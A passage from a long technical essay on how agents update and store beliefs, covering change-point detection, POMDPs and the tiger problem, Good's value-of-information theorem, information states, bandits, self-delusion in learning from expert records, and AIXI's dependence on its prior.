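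Suppose a coin's bias has a 1% chance of changing at each toss, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over the bias after each change. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, three tails in a row make a change just before them more likely than no change. If the 20 tosses after the first 100 include only 2 heads, a change at toss 100 is about 300 million times as probable as no change. Given a change at that point, the agent estimates the probability of heads as 3/22, or about 0.14, because it uses only the tosses after the change.

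Adams and MacKay ran their method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of stock market returns, and the dates of fatal coal mine explosions from 1851 to 1962. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the measurements shifted abruptly, and the uncertainty of the predictions rose just afterwards. These demonstrations did not score the method against others. The method is exact under its assumptions, but the computation per step grows with the number of observations. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001, which makes the method approximate.

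*A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, 2024) classifies methods like these by three choices: how measurements depend on the quantity of interest, what hidden variable describes the change (such as the time since the last change), and what the agent should expect given that variable. A static model specifies only the first, so a designer who uses a static model makes the other two choices without noticing.

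### When old conditions return

A change-point agent starts from its prior after every change, even if it has met the new conditions before. Nassar and colleagues designed Bayes with Adaptive Memory, or BAM, for environments where earlier conditions return. A BAM agent stores its past data in batches. When a new batch arrives, the agent selects the old batches that, when included in its prior, make the new batch most probable, and it ignores the rest. An optional penalty discourages selections that move the prior far from its starting point.

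Suppose somebody brings back the first coin, and 20 tosses show 17 heads. The probability of this result is 0.19 given the first batch alone (90 heads in 100), 0.15 given both old batches, 0.05 given an empty memory, and less than one in a million given the second batch alone (2 heads in 20). BAM therefore keeps the first batch and ignores the second, and its estimate becomes 0.89. The static learner and the one that discounts by 0.9 would both estimate about 0.77.

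In one of Nassar and colleagues' experiments, a coin's bias rose and fell smoothly between 0.2 and 0.8 every 100 steps, and the learners saw 15 tosses per step. BAM followed the bias without a delay, while change-point detection lagged slightly. In another experiment, an agent had to swing a pole upright on a simulated cart while gravity changed every 15 trials, as if the agent were moving between planets. BAM started from scratch on each new planet but quickly recovered good performance when it returned to one. The competing agent started from scratch on every visit. Change-point detection also did well at choosing among 10 slot machines whose payouts switched between two values, but with 50 machines it reset too often, and BAM did better.

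The last experiment used images of handwritten digits rotated by different angles. BAM classified 71.8% of the test images correctly, against 55% for the same kind of model fitted to all the training data at once. BAM had an advantage because it could use ten labelled images from each test group to decide which training batches to keep. BAM also only approximates conditioning, since it picks one selection of old batches, while an exact Bayesian would average over every possible selection. Even 20 old batches allow more than a million selections.

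### A change or a stray reading

An agent that responds quickly to changes will also respond to errors. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison an agent that forgets at a fixed strength β. Before conditioning on each reading, the agent raises its old belief to the power 1 − β, which is the same as discounting by 1 − β. If the sensor's noise has variance R, the variance of the agent's belief settles at βR. Its learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error that it adds to its estimate, settles at β.

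With β = 0.1, a stray reading 50 units from the truth moves the estimate by 5 units. But if the quantity itself jumps by 50 units, the agent needs 22 readings to bring its error below 5. With β = 0.5, it needs only four readings, but a stray reading moves the estimate by 25 units.

Shinohara and colleagues propose an agent that waits before it decides. After a reading that is surprising given its current uncertainty, it works out a forgetting strength but doesn't use it yet. When the next reading arrives, the agent tries two updates, one with forgetting and one without, and adopts the one that leaves that reading less surprising. Forgetting here also widens the noise that the agent attributes to its sensor. (This adjustment of the likelihood is the "inverse" part of the name.)

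They tested the new agent on an average that could jump anywhere between 0 and 100, with stray readings drawn from the same range, so that no single reading could distinguish a jump from an error. Jumps and stray readings were equally common, at 0.1%, 1% or 5% of steps each. At each rate, they ran 1,000 simulations and scored 100,000 steps of each. At the 1% rate, the new agent's forgetting strength averaged 0.58 on the first reading after a jump, against 0.09 after a stray reading. They also tried fixed strengths at intervals of 0.02, and none gave smaller errors than the new agent after both jumps and stray readings. At the 5% rate, however, some fixed strengths gave a smaller error over the whole simulation, because the new agent's delay added to its error so often.

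Another agent knew the true rates and sensor noise. At every rate, its overall error was smaller than that of the agent that waited, but it recovered less well from stray readings. After each reading, it merged its three explanations (a jump, an error or ordinary noise) into one average and one variance. An exact Bayesian would have kept them separate and could usually have identified the right one from the next reading, so the poorer recovery isn't evidence against exact conditioning.

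### When no hypothesis is true

Each of these remedies replaces one model of change with another, and the new model may be wrong too. If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent usually becomes certain of the one that predicts best, even though it is false. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and an agent considers only 50% and 80%, which it initially thinks equally likely. Its average surprise per toss would be 1 bit under the first hypothesis and 0.92 bits under the second. This difference accumulates, so after 100 tosses the odds are typically around 200 to 1 in favour of 80%, and they keep growing. In general, belief concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest average surprise, as long as the agent did not rule it out at the start and the averages converge.

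A static model of a changing world can settle on a value that is usually wrong. In Nassar and colleagues' experiment, a coin's bias rose and fell between 0.2 and 0.8, and the static learner converged on the average, 0.5, and became extremely confident in it. After ten full cycles, or 15,000 tosses, its estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.004, although the true bias was often 0.3 away.

The belief may also never settle. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only two chances of heads, 0.9 and 0.1. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, so the tosses favour neither in the long run. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so the odds move back and forth and reach ever greater extremes. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that the agent is more than 99.9% certain of one of the two hypotheses. If the tosses continue, it will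 change its mind again and again, yet be almost certain most of the time.

A wider set of hypotheses doesn't always help a static learner. Suppose it considers every bias from 0 to 1, and the true bias alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, with each period ten times as long as the one before. The learner's estimate swings between about 0.83 and 0.17 forever, while its posterior standard deviation shrinks towards zero.

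### Should an agent keep its raw data?

royf meant his advice to update and then forget for a perfect agent, and his post also lists reasons for people to remember. They can use old data to examine their own faulty reasoning, and they can share evidence, which lets others update more reliably than a report of someone's conclusions would. Shmi asked how anyone could examine their reasoning after discarding the data that led to it. Shmi also objected that nobody is infallible except the Pope. Another commenter, timtyler, thought that an agent should ideally store a somewhat compressed version of all its sense data, though this is often too expensive.

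royf's explanation of why people need old data was that they update poorly. But an agent that never makes a mistake in its arithmetic can need the original data too. The static learner keeps only its counts, 92 heads and 28 tails. If it later wonders whether somebody swapped the coin, the counts can't help, because they would be the same if the tails had been spread evenly over all 120 tosses. The full sequence settles the matter. A swap after toss 100 makes that sequence about 30 billion times as probable as a single unknown bias does. The counts are a sufficient statistic for the bias of a coin that never changes, and they stop being sufficient as soon as the agent considers that it might.

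An agent could avoid this problem by allowing for change in its model from the start, but then it may not be able to discard much of its data. Adams and MacKay's method keeps separate counts for the last toss, the last two, the last three and so on. Subtracting each count from the next recovers every toss, so before any pruning the agent has in effect stored the whole sequence.

The commenters therefore have the better case for any agent that might later want to add a hypothesis, while royf is right about an agent whose hypotheses already include the truth. His own closing remark, that only conclusions and not data can be falsified, supports keeping the data, since a record of the tosses stays correct when the model fails. He is also right to warn against recycling arguments. An agent that returns to old data has to start from its original prior, because its current belief already reflects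 that data and updating on it again would count it twice.

People seem to share the commenters' caution. *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?* (Kang, Agranov and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 860 people. A computer secretly picked one of two bags, one with six red balls and four blue and the other with four red and six blue. Participants were told how likely each bag was to be picked, saw between 1 and 15 draws, and estimated the probability that the computer had picked the mostly red bag. After 20 tasks, they practised adding new evidence in two ways, starting either from their own earlier estimate or from the original information. They then chose which of the two they wanted to see in later tasks.

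Of the 427 people who expected a new draw in those tasks, 68% preferred to go back to the original information. Many people had only a weak preference. When Kang and colleagues asked the 427 whether they would switch for five cents, only 30% still chose the original information and 13% still chose their own estimate. Among the other 433, who knew that no new draw was coming, 60% still wanted to see the old draws again.

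Most people who had wanted the old draws did not object to summaries in general. When the computer offered the exact Bayesian probability as a third option, 76% of these people in the first group chose it instead. Participants were also more likely to want to go back to the draws in tasks where they had felt unsure (72%) than in tasks where they had felt confident (56%).

This experiment supports royf's explanation more than the argument about faulty models. The bag stayed the same throughout each task and the participants knew what both bags contained, so they had reason to doubt only their own calculations. Their doubts were a poor guide to what would help them. In the practice tasks, about half did better with the original information and about half with their own estimate, and those who did better with the original information were no more likely to ask for it.

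## How much of its knowledge does an agent need in order to act well?

A belief contains everything an agent's history reveals about the current state of the world. Someone who has to report an accurate probability, like the people who watched draws from a bag, can use all of that information. An agent that only has to choose actions may do just as well with much less of it. How much it needs depends on its rewards and on how its actions affect the world.

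### Why the belief is enough

Researchers usually study this question with a POMDP. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives the agent a reward R(w, a) for taking action a in world state w. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ.

An agent that has its exact belief B gains nothing by also storing its history. The reward it should expect from action a is Σᵥ B(v) · R(v, a), which depends on the past only through B. The belief and the action also determine the probability of each possible next observation and, once that observation arrives, the next belief. Two agents with different histories but the same belief should therefore expect the same rewards from the same plan. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2006) credits this result to a 1965 paper by Karl Åström.

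Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, use Bayesian conditioning to turn a partially observable Markov decision process into a fully observable problem whose state is the agent's own belief. They acknowledge that such an agent seems to earn rewards merely for believing it is in a good state. This does no harm if the agent's model is right, because the belief then gives the true probability of each state. If the model is wrong, however, the agent may work towards beliefs with a higher expected reward than it will actually get.

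An agent without memory can do badly even in a world with only two states. Spaan describes an example by Satinder Singh and colleagues in which the two states look identical. One action moves the agent from the first state to the second, and the other moves it back. Each move earns 1, while the wrong action leaves the agent where it was and earns −1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the state would earn 10 in total. An agent without memory that always takes the same action moves once at best and then earns −1 at every step, for a total of −8. Choosing at random earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate actions and earn at least 8 wherever it starts. Fox notes that the gap between the best policies with and without memory can be arbitrarily large.

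### The value of a belief

The value V(B) of a belief is the expected total reward of an agent that starts with that belief and acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(B) = maxₐ [ Σᵥ B(v) · R(v, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | B, a) · V(Bₐₒ) ]

where Bₐₒ is the belief after the agent takes action a and observes o. For each action, the equation adds the reward the agent expects now to the discounted average value of the beliefs it might have next. The best action is the one with the highest total.

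This function, V, is convex, meaning that the value of a belief halfway between two others is never more than the average of their values. A plan is a first action together with a response to every possible series of later observations. Each plan has an expected total reward in each world state, and its value to an uncertain agent is the average of these totals, weighted by the agent's belief. With only two states, each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of them. The agent picks the plan whose line is highest at its current belief, so V is the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards.

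Kaelbling and colleagues explain the graph's shape by what an agent can do with its knowledge. Near the ends of the graph, the agent is sure enough of the state to match its action to it, but near the middle it is too unsure to do so.

### The tiger problem

A well-known example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent can open a door, for a reward of 10 if the prize is there and -100 if the tiger is. It can also listen, for a reward of -1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The tiger stays where it is until the agent opens a door. Then the problem restarts, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

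Reports of "left" and "right" cancel out, so the belief depends only on how far one side leads:

| Lead | Probability that the leading side has the tiger | Expected reward for opening the other door | Reduction in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 0.95 |

After one report, opening the other door earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After two reports that agree, it earns 6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best policy for an agent that plays indefinitely with discounted rewards is to listen until one side leads by two reports, then open the other door.

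At that point the agent has 0.8 bits of information about where the tiger is. Opening the door is the best action available, but it leaves the agent with no information about the present state, because its memory contains nothing about where the next tiger will be. An agent that tried to know as much as possible about the tiger would never open a door, and would incur a penalty of 1 at every step.

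The right amount of knowledge also depends on whether more tigers will follow. Reaching a lead of two takes 2.7 reports on average, and the agent earns 4.0 per tiger, or 1.08 per step. Waiting for a lead of three takes 4.2 reports and earns 5.2 per tiger, but only 0.98 per step. If there were just one tiger and no discount, the agent should wait for a lead of three. With more tigers to come, it does better to act on the weaker evidence of a lead of two.

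Kaelbling and colleagues found that with exactly two steps left in the game and no discount, the agent should instead listen first, whatever it believes. If it opened a door at once, it would know nothing about where the next tiger was, so its best last step would be to listen, for a reward of −1. Listening first gives the same −1, and the report can still improve the agent's final choice.

### When is free evidence worth having?

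The tiger agent has to weigh the benefit of each report against the utility it gives up to get it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Leonard Savage with the result as well.

The proof uses the same argument as the convexity of V. Let U(B, a) be the expected utility of act a under belief B, and let c be the best act without looking. If the agent looks and observes o, its belief becomes Bₒ, and it picks the best act for that belief. Then

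Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ U(Bₒ, a) ≥ Σₒ P(o) · U(Bₒ, c) = U(B, c)

The inequality holds because the agent can still choose c after looking, and will choose something else only if it expects to do better. The equality holds because an exact Bayesian's possible later beliefs average out to its present one. Looking has positive value exactly when some possible observation would make another act strictly better than c.

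Information in bits is therefore a poor guide to the value of evidence. Suppose the agent faces a single tiger and can walk away with nothing instead of opening a door. Without any reports, it should walk away. One free report gives it 0.39 bits about the tiger, but opening a door would still lose 6.5 on average. The agent should therefore walk away whatever it hears, so the report is worth nothing. Two free reports give it 0.60 bits on average. They agree 74.5% of the time, and the agent can then expect to gain by opening a door, so the two reports are worth 4.98.

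Good's proof assumes that the agent updates by conditioning and maximises expected utility. Graves extends it to agents that follow Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Getting the evidence must also not use up anything the agent values, including time and effort, and the act of looking must not affect how well the available acts turn out. Looking at a coin under a cup would break this last condition if someone were offering bets on the coin only to people who hadn't looked. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion clearly false when stated without such restrictions.

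The expected utility in Good's theorem also comes from the agent's own probabilities. The agent that mistook a constantly flipping switch for a fixed one would have expected to benefit from its second reading, but that reading left it with no information about the switch. Under the theorem, it is rational for such an agent to look, even though it may be worse off afterwards.

### What an agent can leave out of its belief

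Suppose the agent with the tiger also gets noisy reports about whether it is raining. Its exact belief now covers four states, one for each combination of tiger position and weather. If the rain has no effect on the tiger, the rewards or the agent's hearing, the agent can ignore the weather and act just as well.

An agent may still need to know about something that is irrelevant to the reward. If rain drowned out the tiger, for example, the agent would need to know about the weather to judge how far to trust what it heard. An opponent's recklessness matters in poker for the same reason.

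Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state exactly what a memory must contain. They call the agent's memory state an information state if it meets two conditions:

- it gives the same expected reward for each action as the full history does;
- it gives the same probabilities for the next memory state, after each action, as the full history does.

If this memory is enough to predict both the rewards and its own future values, an agent that uses only the memory can earn as much reward as one that stores everything. The argument is the same as for the belief. When the rain is harmless, the probability that the tiger is on the left meets both conditions.

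Sinha and Mahajan also show that one can require the memory to predict the next observation instead of predicting itself, which is easier to check. This condition can be stricter than the agent needs, because in the example the agent would have to track the weather to predict the reports about rain.

An agent sometimes needs very little of its exact belief to act well. In a Kalman-type system where the penalty grows as the square of the error, it needs only its current estimate once the variance has settled, because the readings don't affect the variance.

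The tiger agent can act well without probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that its best action depends only on which of a few ranges its belief falls into. The agent can therefore use what they call a plan graph, a set of memory states with an action for each and a rule for moving to another after each observation. The states track the lead, which is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Starting from even odds, the agent needs five states, one for no lead and one for a lead of one or two on each side. If listening were right only 65% of the time, it would have to wait for a lead of five and would need eleven states. Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general limit on how large the best plan graph can be for a problem of a given size.

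### Planning with a limited set of beliefs

An agent may be able to compute its belief but not work out how to act on it. Pineau and colleagues report that robots could easily track beliefs over a million states in real time, whereas exact planning seemed infeasible beyond a few dozen states. One reason is the number of possible plans. The tiger problem has only three actions and two observations, but it allows 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most plans are never the best at any belief, and Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the 27 two-step plans are worth keeping. But finding the plans worth keeping takes a lot of computation in larger problems.

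Pineau and colleagues' method, point-based value iteration, plans for a limited set of beliefs, say 50. For each one it stores the best plan it has found. To plan one step further ahead, it tries every action at each of the 50 beliefs, works out which belief would follow each possible observation, and looks up the stored plan that does best there. It keeps the best result for each starting belief, so it still has at most 50 plans. It can then add more beliefs, preferably ones the agent could reach, and repeat until it runs out of time.

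The method comes with a guarantee. Let D be the difference between the largest and smallest rewards. Let d be the distance from the worst-covered belief to the nearest one in the set, found by adding up the differences in the probabilities of all the states. Then the method's estimate of a belief's value is wrong by at most

D · d / (1 − γ)²

For the tiger, D is 110. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the set contains eleven evenly spaced beliefs: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The belief farthest from the set differs from the nearest belief in it by 0.05 in the probability of each side, so d is 0.1 and the bound is 1,100. The bound is useless here, because every possible total lies between −1,000 and 100.

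Pineau and colleagues point out that the set only has to cover the beliefs an agent can reach. Starting from even odds, the tiger agent can reach only beliefs that correspond to one side leading by a whole number of reports, or to a tie. If the set contains the eleven beliefs from a lead of five on one side to a lead of five on the other, every other reachable belief is within 0.00035 of one in the set, and the bound falls to about 3.8.

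Point-based value iteration simplifies the agent's plan but not its memory. The agent must still keep an exact belief, and computing that belief requires a correct model. Pineau and colleagues used the method to solve problems with around a thousand states, about ten times as many as more traditional methods could handle.

### Simpler memories and what they guarantee

Many reinforcement learners have no model of the world and can't compute a belief. They rely on some other agent state, which they update from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes a trained system's memory as an approximation to the belief, limited by the system's capacity and data. The paper adds that systems store this memory in different ways, such as in a compressed running summary, a list of past inputs or a searchable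 external store.

An agent state that nearly meets the conditions for an information state is nearly as good as one. Suppose that, after any history, its predictions of reward are wrong by at most ε, and that its probabilities for any event involving the next memory state are wrong by at most η. If the agent plans as though these predictions were exact, it loses at most

2(ε + γ · η · K) / (1 − γ)

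of its expected total reward, where K is the difference between the highest and lowest values it assigns to its memory states. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors over the agent's expected lifetime. The factor of 2 allows for errors that make the best action look worse than it is and another look better.

Sinha and Mahajan call such a memory an approximate information state, and describe how researchers have used the idea to improve standard learning algorithms. A learner can compare its predictions with what happens and adjust its memory to predict better, without computing a belief. But the guarantee is weak in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and both errors at 0.01, the agent might lose 2 out of a possible 10. The errors also have to be small after every history, but a learner can measure them only on the histories it meets.

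The simplest agent state is a window of recent observations and actions. Fox mentions agents that learned to play Atari video games from only the four latest screen images. Several images together show where a ball is and which way it is moving, which is often all a player needs. A window is generally not an information state, as Sinha and Mahajan point out, but it can come close when the influence of old observations fades quickly.

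This influence doesn't fade while the tiger stays in place. Suppose an agent remembers only the two most recent reports since it last opened a door, and acts when they agree. After hearing "left", "right" and "right", it opens the left door. But given all three reports, the probability that the tiger is on the right is only 0.85, and opening the left door loses 6.5 on average. This agent opens the wrong door 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for an agent that keeps count of all the reports, and earns 0.67 per step instead of 1.08.

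Sometimes the information an agent lacks is how many steps it has taken. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent moves along an endless row of numbered cells. In each cell, one of two actions earns 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the other earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only which of two colours its cell has, and the colour doesn't settle which action is right. With γ = 0.9, the best fixed rule for choosing an action from the colour earns 4.0. An agent that counts its steps can follow a list of actions prepared in advance and earn the maximum of 10 without looking at the colours.

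Fox shows that a designer can treat an agent's memory as part of the world, so that writing to memory is an action and reading it is an observation. The agent itself is then memoryless, and its policy for acting includes choosing what to write to memory.

### Do capable agents have to model the world?

An information state is enough for acting well, but an agent may act well without one. Several recent papers try to prove that competence requires some such knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent fully observes a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent always responds in the same way to the same goal and history, and its chance of success at every goal is at least 1 − f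 times the best possible.

They prove that anyone who can observe how this agent responds to different goals can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

If P is 0.5, the goals have up to 101 sub-goals and f is 10%, the error is at most 0.075.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp with some unknown probability. The agent starts with action a to bet that the lamp will come on at most k times in 100 presses, or with action b to bet that it will come on more than k times. A competent agent chooses the bet it is more likely to win. If it chooses b for low values of k and switches to a at around k = 70, then each press has about a 70% chance of turning on the lamp.

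Richens and colleagues also tested agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. A version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns the agent's model of change, p, not its belief. The agent sees the whole world state, so it has nothing to infer about the present, and its knowledge of p is built into its policy. They add that a policy can contain a model even if the agent doesn't use it to plan.

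How much an agent must know depends on its goals as much as on its skill. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step, nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its policy, even roughly. In the lamp example, the agent has to know the probability because the goals depend on it. Likewise, in the tiger problem, the rewards determine how much an agent has to know.

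*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state, provided that f is below one half. In the extended proof, a policy that chooses its first action carefully and then moves at random, ignoring every observation, is optimal. This policy needs to know the odds in advance but nothing about its current state, so the proof doesn't show that such agents need beliefs.

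Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If they referred only to observations, an agent could act optimally without knowing the transition probabilities, for example in a world where every state looks the same. Moving at random is good enough only because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might fail if delay were penalized.

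*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which environment it is in and can learn about it only from its own experience. Anything the agent knows about its environment must therefore be in its memory.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with low average regret (shortfall from the best possible performance) under partial observability must have belief-like memory. The theorems allow the agent to choose randomly and don't require it to be optimal or to have an explicit model. Like Richens and colleagues, Nayebi reduces prediction to bets between two outcomes.

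An agent may need memory to do well on such bets. Suppose two histories are equally likely, and an event has a 90% chance of following one and a 10% chance of following the other. An agent that remembers which history occurred can win 90% of its bets on whether the event will happen. If its memory is the same after both histories, it wins only 50%, so an agent with an average regret below 0.4 must keep some trace of the difference. If the chances were 51% and 49%, an agent that forgot the history would lose only one more bet in a hundred, so it could still have low regret.

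## What can go wrong when an agent learns by acting?

The agent with the tiger knew how accurate its hearing was and what opening a door would do, but many agents have to learn such things. Suppose a player has two slot machines. She knows that machine A pays $1 on 60% of plays. Machine B also pays $1 with some fixed probability, but she doesn't know what it is and initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Researchers call this kind of problem, a choice among options with unknown payoffs, a bandit. The player can learn about machine B only by playing it, so what she observes now depends on what she does.

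### Unknown rules as part of the hidden state

An agent can treat Machine B's probability as part of the hidden world state, like the wind speed in the Mars rover example, except that the probability never changes. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this approach to the unknown chance of every transition and reward. The agent then plans with a "hyper-state", which combines the state it can see with its belief about those chances. The survey traces this model, called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, to work by Duff in 2002.

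An agent that maximises expected reward in this larger problem explores without being told to. If machine B wins on its first play, the player's probability that it will win again rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it loses, the probability falls to 1/3. With one play left, she should choose machine A. With three plays left, the best plan that starts with B earns $1.78 on average, against $1.80 from A. With four, the best plan that starts with B earns $2.43, against $2.40 from A, so she should start with B. She gives up an average of ten cents on the first play to get information she can use in the next three. If B loses that first play, she plays A from then on.

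*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this an elegant solution to the conflict between exploring unfamiliar options and exploiting the best one found so far. It also takes a lot of computation, because the player needs a plan for every possible set of wins and losses. With two unknown machines, 100 plays can produce 176,851 different sets. With ten machines, there are about 5 × 10²¹.

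### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

In the formulas for computing a belief, the agent's action appears only in the prediction step, because it may change the world. It doesn't appear in the update step, because in royf's cycle the agent chooses its action from its memory alone. Someone who knew that memory would learn nothing more about the present world state from seeing the action.

Other people's actions are different, because those people may know things the agent doesn't. This causes trouble when a system learns a model from records of an expert and then uses it to choose its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. From records of the expert, a system learns that the opened box always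 contains the prize, which is accurate for the expert. But if the system picks box 1 at random and then conditions on that choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Evidence may not correct the mistake. Suppose one lever pays out 60% of the time and another 40%, and an expert who knows which is better pulls it 90% of the time. The system starts with a probability of 0.5 that lever 1 is better, pulls lever 1, and wins nothing. The probability should fall to 0.4. But if the system also treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds in favour of lever 1 by nine, while the loss multiplies them by only two thirds, so the probability rises to 0.86. The system will then probably pull lever 1 again, which will convince it further whether it wins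 or loses. It soon becomes almost certain that one of the levers is better, and which one it settles on depends mostly on chance.

The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, which means that the system set it without access to the hidden fact. In the theory of causation, the notation do(a) marks an action of this kind. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are

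P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The first line is right for an expert's action and the second for the system's own. They differ only in P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The system can still learn from what its action brings about, which is in the last factor.

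Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun built a method for choosing actions on this distinction, in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008). Their Bayesian control rule draws each new action from the distribution

P(Aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁), …, do(aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. After losing on lever 1, it would act on the hypothesis "lever 1 is better" 40% of the time. Since the expert pulls the worse lever 10% of the time, the agent would pull lever 1 again with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

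Ortega and Braun prove that this agent ends up behaving as the expert would if two conditions hold, boundedness and consistency. Boundedness is related to ergodicity, which roughly means that nothing the agent does has permanent effects. Consistency requires that hypotheses the agent can't tell apart recommend the same behaviour. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) applies the rule to worlds whose transition probabilities the agent doesn't know. Ortega and Braun point out that the rule does not solve the Bayes-adaptive problem, because it never calculates the value of information.

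Self-delusion doesn't affect every agent. If the system can see where the prize is before it chooses, it learns nothing new from its choice, and both formulas give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues add that reinforcement learning normally avoids the mistake, because its models treat the action as an input and assign it no probability. The danger is greatest for systems that learn to predict whole records of behaviour, such as language models. Their paper opens with an imaginary fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it several times, and each time it accepts the correction and then brings up cheeseburgers again.

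Using such a model to predict what people did when things went well can cause the same error. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a system whose goal is to stay dry on a walk consults records of walks on which people stayed dry. In those records, nobody who left their umbrella at home met rain. If the system conditions on a dry walk without an umbrella, it will conclude that it won't rain today, although its goal of staying dry is not evidence about the weather.

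Using the second formula correctly requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box put the prize into it, the agent could infer the prize's new location from its choice, just as the card sharp knows the order of a deck he has arranged. An agent's past action can also be evidence if the agent has forgotten its reason for acting. Someone who finds that they packed an umbrella this morning may reasonably infer that they saw a forecast of rain.

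### Giving up on the better option

An agent that handles its own actions correctly may still fail to collect the evidence it needs. Suppose the player with the two machines has no fixed number of plays but discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9, and machine B really pays 70% of the time. The Bayes-optimal policy is to try B first. If B loses, which happens 30% of the time, her probability that it will win next time falls to 1/3. The possible benefit of another try is then too small to make up for the expected loss, so she moves to machine A. She already knows how often A pays, so she learns nothing by playing it. Her belief about B therefore never changes, and she plays A forever even though B is better.

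Her belief about machine B contains everything her one play revealed, and royf's inequality holds at every step, but the inequality doesn't require her to make another observation.

Economists and statisticians call this incomplete learning. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Rothschild proved in 1974 that it can happen with two machines like these, and later authors extended the result to machines with other kinds of payoffs. The survey adds that discounting is essential to incomplete learning. Kelly proved in 1981 that under a version of the optimal rule without discounting, the player eventually learns which machine is best.

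### AIXI and the choice of prior

One might try to avoid such failures by giving the agent a wide enough set of hypotheses. An extreme case is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It is a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on those with shorter programs. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it exactly, but researchers have used it as a theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent.

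Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches, over time, what the best policy would earn from the same point. In some environments AIXI stops exploring too early to achieve this.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of programming language can determine how AIXI behaves. AIXI's prior depends on the lengths of programs, which vary with the language they are written in. The paper explains that this choice hardly matters for a system that only predicts, because changing the language changes the number of mistakes it makes on any computable sequence by at most a constant.

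Their proof takes any policy π that a computer could carry out, however bad, and constructs a prior that makes AIXI follow it. Let ξ be AIXI's original mixture of environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior puts most of its weight on ν and the rest on ξ, in these proportions:

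weight of ν = 1 / (1 + ε), weight of ξ = ε / (1 + ε)

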